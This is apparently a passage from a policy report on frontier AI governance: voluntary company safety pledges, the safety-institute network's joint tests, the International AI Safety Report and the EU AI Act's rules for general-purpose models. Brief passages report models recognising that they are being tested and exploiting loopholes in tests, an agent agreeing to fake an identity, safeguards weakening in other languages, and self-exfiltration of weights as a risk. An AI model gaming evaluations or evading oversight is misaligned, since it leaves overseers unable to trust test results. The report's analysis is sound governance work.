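The two studies rank the companies similarly, but they are not fully independent. The institute took its framework indicators and some of the evidence behind them from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their study. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that several of the institute's reviewers are well known for warning about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their weights, because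 their customers choose their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about some indicators, but Mistral was already releasing open models when it promised to publish a framework.

Both studies also rely heavily on what companies disclose, so scores will be too low for a company with careful staff and a vague framework, and too high for one that ignores its detailed framework. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI as an example of the second problem, because it committed to sharing evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its testing.

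### How companies have rewritten their frameworks

Several companies have since loosened their rules, often by tying them to what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). The company had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk".

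Google DeepMind made a similar change in version 3.0 of its framework, which lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues found that the framework's thresholds had also become vaguer. The threshold for automated AI research used to give twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but now refers only to "historical rates", which an outsider would find much harder to check. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version in August omitted. Grok 4, released between the two, exceeded the draft thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

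Anthropic made the most discussed change on 24 February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports the company's argument that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. The company also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since reaching one would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

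Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a public list of non-binding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. The reports also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, partly because a footnote in the old policy had already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if rivals did not match them. They still worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the added transparency. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, its fifth version in under five months.

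The Seoul pledge allows a company to change its approach if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic published its reasons at length, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at Google DeepMind and xAI. On that reading, Anthropic complied with the pledge even though it gave up the most important promise, while the other two companies made smaller changes that did not comply.

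On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had critical cyber capabilities, one of the highest thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Eleven days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. There may be good reasons to revise thresholds that old, but when a company revises a threshold just as its model reaches it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the threshold ever constrained the company. By December OpenAI had publicly released GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from the same line. Clause IV permits this if the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI again decides whether they are.

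### The G7's code and reporting framework

The G7 governments tried to make company practices easier to compare. They started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. It produced a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The governments later asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

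The OECD launched its reporting framework on 7 February 2025, after a pilot with twenty organisations. The last four companies joined the Seoul pledges the same day. The framework is a questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD publishes organisations' answers in full but does not certify them. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes the OECD's warning that a place on its list is not an endorsement.

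The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from a civil society group, still lists 25 organisations as of 4 May 2026, so participation seems to have stalled. When the Future of Life Institute checked, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had filed reports, but Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries. The three Chinese companies in the institute's index had not filed either, but China is not a G7 member.

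In May 2026 the OECD released a shorter version of the reporting framework with a simpler interface, meant especially to help small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). Organisations can file at any time, but the OECD encouraged them to do so by 1 September to be included in its next review. The new version may well attract more reports, but it seems unlikely to bring in Meta or xAI, which had ample resources to complete the old one.

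G7 leaders met at Évian, in France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, and their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that France took the unprecedented step of inviting AI executives to a working lunch with the leaders, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. One of the nine declarations the leaders adopted is on protecting children online, and it covers age-appropriate chatbots and joint action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. The leaders also discussed supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The OECD can run the questionnaire without the leaders' help, but two of the companies at the lunch had never filed a report, and the leaders did not use their texts to request one.

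### Why the pledges bind weakly

Each company chooses its own thresholds, so there is no common measure of compliance. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce, partly because a company may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, and so stay below its own limit. The Seoul commitments also assign no one to inspect the companies. Companies told the Future of Life Institute how far they had implemented their frameworks, and the institute had no means of checking their answers.

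A company that breaks its pledge also faces no penalty beyond the risk of bad publicity, which matters more to some companies than to others. Keeping the pledge, meanwhile, imposes burdens that rivals can avoid. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that this creates constant pressure to weaken the commitments, and rates voluntary company pledges as "failing" on four of its six dimensions of governance. Companies face the same prisoner's dilemma as states. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for the option of slowing down or pausing, but only if competitors in several countries stopped too, under terms that each could verify.

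Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul pledges in 2024 but said that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported.

### From pledge to legal duty

The pledges helped to spread the practice of publishing safety frameworks, which gave regulators existing examples to work from. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the Seoul summit, but several other companies published theirs only as the deadline approached. The twelve frameworks have a good deal in common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies plan to test whether models are nearing dangerous capabilities, protect model weights more strictly as capabilities grow, add safeguards before deployment, and set conditions for stopping.

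In Seoul, companies pledged to demonstrate compliance "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks", and some of this wording carried over into later rules. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. It adds a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but as Stelling and colleagues point out, it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since a vague commitment is harder to break. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also requires a framework, but signatories send it to the AI Office.

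Companies have begun to write separate documents for these laws. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a Frontier Governance Framework covering the Californian law and the EU code. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework for voluntary practices that go beyond legal requirements.

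## The network of safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report

The Seoul pledges left each company to judge its own models. Governments can verify a company's claims only if they can test models themselves and agree on what the results mean. The summits led to two lasting efforts to make this possible: a network of AI safety institutes and a scientific report that independent experts write for governments.

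### From two institutes to a network of ten

Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes in the week of the Bletchley summit. The British one grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. The American one became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurement methods and does not regulate companies.

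In Seoul, leaders attached a statement of intent on AI safety science to their declaration. Six months later, the United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined although it had not signed the leaders' declaration. China is not a member. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the delegates in San Francisco pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against deepfakes and fraud.

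Several of these bodies then dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose tasks include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

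The new name suits the network's work fairly well, since its members had concentrated on testing methods from the start. The American position changed more than the work did, but the network partly survived the change of government in Washington. The Trump administration stayed in the network and hosted the San Diego meeting, and CAISI (2026) promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. However, the United States did not take part in the network's joint test of July 2025.

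In 2026 the network has mainly produced guidance. Its members met in Seoul in July, alongside a machine-learning conference, as they completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). The document is for third-party evaluators (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026) and covers choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. The members plan to write about AI agents next. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026) looked for joint tests published up to October 2026 and found none later than the one from July 2025.

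### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint tests.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Institutes recorded as running models | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore | 9.4 points between institutes on reading comprehension |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Harmful and borderline requests in ten languages; cybersecurity tests | Singapore, UK, Japan, Australia | AI judge and humans differed on 18.9% of Japanese responses |
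| Agents, July 2025 | Unnamed open and closed models | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; 119 hacking challenges | Singapore, UK, France, South Korea, Australia, EU AI Office | AI judges and humans differed on up to 41% of tasks in a language |

In the pilot, three institutes tested the same model on the same public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* records that Singapore at first measured 89.9% on school maths problems, while the American institute measured 96.4%. The teams compared their code and the model's transcripts and traced the gap to two small differences in how their software picked the answer out of the model's text and how much text they let the model write. After corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

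The differences in reading comprehension scores were deliberate. Britain scored the model at 73.3 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent time tuning its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The lower scores show roughly what a casual user would get, and the highest shows what a more determined user could get. For dangerous capabilities, a government usually needs to know what the determined user could get.

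The second exercise tested whether safeguards hold in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards held slightly less well in most languages than in English. The institutes also had a third model grade the responses, and in six of the ten languages its grades differed from the human reviewers' more than 5% of the time. Often a response opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the third model accepted it because of the warning.

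The Canadian team also encountered a legal problem with a prompt about intellectual property. It concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a helpful answer would not break Canadian law. Countries that want a common test of unlawful behaviour must first decide which country's law to apply.

The third exercise covered agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that the better of two agents behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. These figures are rough because each comes from a single run of 156 tasks. The AI judges did worse than in the previous exercise. When a task asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, the judges classified the request as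 benign.

For the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office changed one setting at a time to see which affected the results. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect on success in the main statistical analysis, and making the output more random hurt only one of the two models. Errors in the tests also caused some failures, including four of ten attempts at a task that referred to a file by the wrong name. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts, though the model might have failed some of those anyway. Such faults are a concern in tests for dangerous capabilities because they make a model look safer than it is.

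### Why states need comparable tests

Suppose ministers had agreed in Paris that a model needs extra safeguards once it scores 80 on a given test. If scores had varied between countries as they did on the reading benchmark, the same model would have crossed the threshold in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore. A company could then take its model to whichever country's method gave the lowest score. A government that suspected another of lax testing could not easily tell whether a low score reflected bad faith or a different limit on answer length.

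Singapore and Britain each have their own testing software, but both gain from comparable results, so voluntary guidance may be enough for them to agree on a method. That is less likely once a test result can delay a release or cost a company money, since a government might then want its own companies to pass.

The pilot shows that testers can close a gap of six points within weeks if they exchange code and transcripts. Friendly governments can share these fairly easily. The United States and China would probably find it much harder, especially for cyber or biological weapons, where evaluators have good reason to keep their test questions secret.

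### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also asked for a shared assessment of the evidence on advanced AI. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit and the first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed in October and November 2025, and a second edition in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report was too slow. Measures of AI capability soon go out of date. The second edition, for example, put the length of coding task that agents could reliably complete at about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

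More than thirty writers, led by Yoshua Bengio, produced *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The British institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated experts to an advisory panel, as did the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The United States nominated an expert for the 2025 edition but not for this one, although many of the writers work at American institutions, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed the draft.

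The panel gives only technical advice. The writers consider comments from the panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society, and adopt them "where appropriate". Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text, which makes no policy recommendations and does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government. Where the evidence leaves a question open, the writers give the range of plausible answers. For example, they think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically.

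Governments do not approve the International AI Safety Report line by line, as they do the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers. Bengio's team can therefore work faster and publish unwelcome findings without any government's permission. But a government can also praise the report without accepting anything in it. It would be harder for a government to disown a summary that its own officials had approved.

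The second edition covers only risks from the most capable models, partly to complement the UN's new scientific panel on AI. It leaves out subjects that the first edition included, such as bias, copyright and environmental impact.

The International AI Safety Report finds that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. The institutes saw signs of this in their July 2025 exercise, when one agent agreed to create a fake identity but added a caution about using "such simulations" responsibly. If models behave better in tests than in real use, closer agreement between institutes will not solve the problem, because they could all reach the same wrong result.

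The International AI Safety Report also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while governments that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is an argument for rules that governments can revise quickly. Such rules could be voluntary or binding, since a statute can fix a duty and leave the technical details to a regulator.

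### Access, resources and authority

Most institutes need a company's consent to test its unreleased or closed models in depth, though they can test open-weight models without permission. The British and American institutes tested an Anthropic model together in 2024. Hersey (2024) reported in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that Britain seemed to be moving away from making such access compulsory. The American institute also relies on voluntary agreements.

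Adan and colleagues cite research showing that many rigorous audits need more access than sending a model questions and reading its answers. Leading developers have since promised to let outside evaluators examine their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) considers how to make the results useful.

Few institutes appear able to run demanding tests regularly. Adan and colleagues recorded every member's role in the three exercises and found that only Singapore and Britain ran models in all of them. They found no record of Canada or Kenya running models in any. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and set the scoring method. Kiswahili, the language in which Kenyan staff were best placed to spot mistakes, was among the languages in which the AI judges were least reliable.

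A lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, because Canada is rich. Canada may have chosen to specialise in translation and analysis, and the published reports may omit some of what the smaller participants did. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of each exercise. More institutes could then repeat a test on their own, which matters if one government is to check another's results.

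Even a well-equipped institute usually has no power to stop a model's release. If British testers found that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, they could warn the company and ministers but could not order the company to withhold the model. Supporters of this arrangement argue that companies show more to testers who cannot punish them. That is plausible but hard to verify, because outsiders do not know what companies have kept from the testers.

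The EU AI Office is an exception in the network because it also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with powers to demand information and impose fines. Yet it has played only a small part in the joint tests. Adan and colleagues found that it only contributed comments to the second exercise and ran cybersecurity tests designed by others in the third.

This double role could give the network's methods legal weight if the AI Office used them to check whether a provider had met its duties. It could also strain the network, because many of the companies the AI Office supervises are American, and CAISI may be reluctant to help improve a test that could lead to a European fine.

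## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

Unlike most safety institutes, the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model and, in serious cases, keep it off the European market. Its powers come from the AI Act, whose chapter on general-purpose models covers much the same dangers as the Bletchley and Seoul texts. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no such chapter, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments added it later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

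### Risk tiers for systems, separate rules for models

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk according to their use. It bans nine practices, listed in the European Commission's *AI Act*, including social scoring and, since December 2026, tools that generate sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, must meet strict requirements, most of which the EU has postponed. Some lower-risk systems, such as chatbots, must meet transparency requirements. Most AI falls into the remaining level and faces few or no new rules.

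The Act regulates general-purpose models by capability rather than by use, because their providers cannot foresee everything that customers will build with them. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties, and providers of the most capable models must also manage systemic risk.

### Reach beyond the EU

Under Article 2, the rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. A Californian developer that sells access to a hospital in Portugal has the same duties as a developer in Paris. To give the AI Office someone to contact, a provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024).

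A foreign company can avoid the Act by staying out of the European market. The EU's leverage over American and Chinese developers therefore depends on how much they want European customers.

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company that keeps its strongest model in-house may therefore escape the rules, at least for a time. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules can cover a model used only for internal processes if those processes are essential to providing a product or service to others, or affect the rights of people in the EU.

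### The threshold for systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

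Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission may also classify a model this way, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, if it decides that the model has an equivalent impact.

The formula C ≈ 6ND (six times the parameters times the training tokens) gives a rough idea of which models cross the threshold. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

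C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is more than three times the threshold, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. A model trained on the same amount of data would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

The calculation assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of them, and N should then count only the parameters in use. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion per token, its training would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Later rounds of training count toward the total, however, and could still take the model over the threshold.

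The Commission must change the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

A provider whose model meets the threshold must notify the Commission. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the provider can also argue that, because of its particular characteristics, the model does not pose systemic risk.

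### What providers must do

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and to give that documentation to the AI Office on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do.

The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including how it will respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining, and must publish a summary of its training data. Providers that release a model's weights and other key information under a free and open-source licence do not have to supply the two kinds of documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still meet the copyright and training-data duties.

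For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- **Evaluation:** test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- **Risk mitigation:** assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use.
- **Incident reporting:** record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", with possible remedies.
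- **Security:** protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack.

An outside body can enforce these legal duties, but Article 55 is not very precise. It does not define adequate protection or specify how much risk may remain after mitigation. Legislators left such details to a code of practice and later technical standards, which are easier to update than the law.

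The duties apply to models released on or after 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

### The AI Office's powers and fines

Only the Commission can enforce these rules, and Article 88 requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National regulators can ask the Commission to act but cannot enforce the rules against model providers themselves. Companies therefore do not face twenty-seven separate supervisors, but enforcement depends heavily on the AI Office's staff and the Commission's willingness to use its powers.

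The mildest power is to request documents or information under Article 91. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model or have independent experts do so if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission may ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also require the provider to turn off logging that would track the evaluation, so that the provider need not learn what the testers asked.

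Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If a provider offers remedies during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make those commitments binding without new legislation.

In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage, for example to health. These measures can include blocking a model's release.

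Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for an intentional or negligent breach of the rules, for supplying misleading information, for refusing access to a model or for ignoring a request under Article 93. A company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of it. Fines must be proportionate, so a minor breach is unlikely to lead to one that large.

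Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years after the infringement ends to impose a fine, though steps in an investigation restart this period. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

An order to withdraw a model would probably threaten the largest developers more than the fine. They can absorb a loss of 3% of turnover, but European customers who have to switch to a rival may not come back.

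The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). They cover companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How experts wrote the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how providers can meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rights holders and national governments took part from July 2024. The experts considered over 1,600 written submissions and comments from 40 workshops. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the Code was adequate.

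The chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories fill in a standard form for each model, including its training data and energy use. They normally have 14 days to answer requests from companies that build on the model. Their web crawlers must not get around paywalls and must obey websites' published instructions.

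The *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A signatory first writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. Then, before releasing a model, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. An appendix names four risks that every such provider must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three closely match the concerns governments raised at Bletchley and Seoul.

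To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company sets "risk tiers", which are measurable levels of capability, and adds a safety margin. Suppose a company sets a tier at the point where novices with the model's help complete half the steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure, and in its test they complete 40%. If the company thinks better prompting could add 15 percentage points, it should treat the model as having reached the tier. The margin addresses one problem the safety institutes found in their joint tests, where careful instructions raised a model's score considerably.

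By the time it releases a model, the signatory must normally give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it decided to do so. The report includes the evaluation results, a sample of the model's outputs and the conditions under which the signatory's reasoning would no longer hold. The signatory updates the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace the current one.

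The Code also defines "without undue delay" by setting deadlines for a company's first report on an incident. The company must report within two days of learning that its model was involved if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death, and within fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The five-day deadline applies if a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems.

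### Who signed

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). An early version of the official list grew to 28 signatories, but the more recent version, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21. Eight small organisations have dropped off and one company has joined. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are on both lists.

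xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Commission's position is that the Code imposes no obligations of its own, and only describes one way to meet those in the Act. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

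Of the twenty companies that made the Seoul pledges, eight signed the whole Code and xAI signed part of it. Mistral, one of the eight, never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. If it has a model with systemic risk, it must now give a framework to the AI Office, which can ask questions that the public could not.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code of practice. A company can refuse, as Meta did, and signatories can withdraw at any time. But refusing has disadvantages, so companies are less free to refuse than they were in Seoul.

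### What signing changes in law

Signatories and non-signatories have the same duties under the Act but prove compliance differently. The AI Office mainly checks whether signatories are following the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* for signatories, a company outside the Code has to explain its own measures and why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

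Signing the Code can also affect a fine, because the Commission must take commitments made under it into account when setting the amount. For the first year, which ended in August 2026, the AI Office promised not to treat signatories as having broken their commitments merely because they had not yet fulfilled them all.

The Code does not create a presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, can do that. The European Parliament's researchers found that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models. A signatory therefore has good evidence of compliance but no guarantee. The Commission could still find that a company that followed the Code broke the law, though this would be awkward because the Commission has called the Code adequate.

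### From the Seoul pledges to evidence of compliance

Several measures in the Code's safety and security chapter closely follow promises that companies made in Seoul. Three of these measures show how the Code makes those promises more specific.

| Seoul pledge | Measure in the Code | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Clause II: set thresholds for intolerable risk | Measure 4.1: define risk tiers and decide whether risks are acceptable | Tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached; the company adds a safety margin |
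| Clause IV: in the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model | Measure 4.2: proceed only if risks are acceptable | The company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again |
| Clause VIII: explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Measure 3.5: give independent evaluators free access after release | Access includes versions with the fewest safeguards, with an exception for models shown to be similarly safe to an earlier one |

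The third measure is the largest change. When Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks in 2025, they found no promise to let outside evaluators report freely. Under the Code, a signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules on disclosure, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

A threshold that a company once chose voluntarily can be used as evidence of whether it has broken the law. If the AI Office suspects that a signatory has released a model that makes serious cyberattacks too easy, it can read the Model Report and check the company's tier, margin and test results against Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the Code. If the company followed both measures, it has strong evidence that it met its duty under Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If it ignored its own tier, the AI Office has evidence of a breach.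 Any fine would be for breaking Article 55, since the Code itself creates no duties.

Companies still choose their own tiers, and the Code does not forbid them from loosening their frameworks. But a signatory has to keep its framework state of the art, record how and why it changed, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. Google DeepMind and xAI, which weakened their frameworks in 2025 without a clear public justification, would now have to justify such changes to the AI Office.

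The public may learn less under the Code than under the Seoul pledges, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where necessary. Outside researchers could grade the Seoul frameworks because they could read them. If companies give the details only to the AI Office, such grading will become harder, and the public will have to trust the Office to do it.

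### Compute as a measure of risk

In a statement published with the safety and security chapter, the experts who led its drafting criticized the compute threshold. They wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the rules on systemic risk, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. The legal definition of systemic risk moves with the most advanced models, but the threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. As training becomes cheaper, it will catch more models that are far from the frontier.

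A dangerous model can also fall far below the training compute threshold, because a small model can become dangerous by learning from the outputs of a larger one.

The threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact justify it, raise the threshold, or add other measures. This flexibility is a good defence of the law's design, but a weaker defence of how it works in practice, because each correction requires the Commission to act. A year after the experts' warning, the Commission had not changed the threshold. If the AI Office has to process many reports on unremarkable models, it will have less time for the few that matter most.

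### Reliance on self-assessment

A provider tests its own model, judges the results and decides whether to release it, and it has an interest in finding the risk acceptable. The Act does not require an independent audit of every model before deployment. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, 62% to 87% of respondents agreed, depending on the type of risk, that such audits would effectively reduce systemic risk, and 98% thought them technically feasible.

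Under the Code, a signatory that does not use an independent evaluator before release must justify this in its Model Report, and one that does must explain its choice of evaluator. The AI Office can also run its own evaluation, with as much access as the company's staff have. Self-assessment backed by possible inspection is a common arrangement, used for company taxes, for example.

Oversight works only if inspections are reasonably likely and the inspectors are competent. The chapter praised the AI Office's technical staff but said there were too few of them. It recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. It also urged the Commission to copy Britain's institute, which pays technical specialists far more than usual government salaries and recruits them in person in California. The chapter also proposed a dedicated channel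 for whistleblowers. This would be particularly useful here because an employee may know that a company's report is misleading long before an inspector could find out.

### The burden on European firms

In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone key parts of the Act for two years. Critics argue that rules of this kind favour large American companies, which can afford lawyers and safety teams, over European firms that are trying to catch up. They also worry about the €15 million figure for fines, because it is a greater burden for small companies.

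Few European firms face the strictest duties. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the systemic-risk threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and found that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. Foreign developers must follow the same rules if they want to sell in Europe. A European company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, and it benefits from the documentation the original developer must supply. Smaller firms that sign the Code can also submit less detailed Model Reports.

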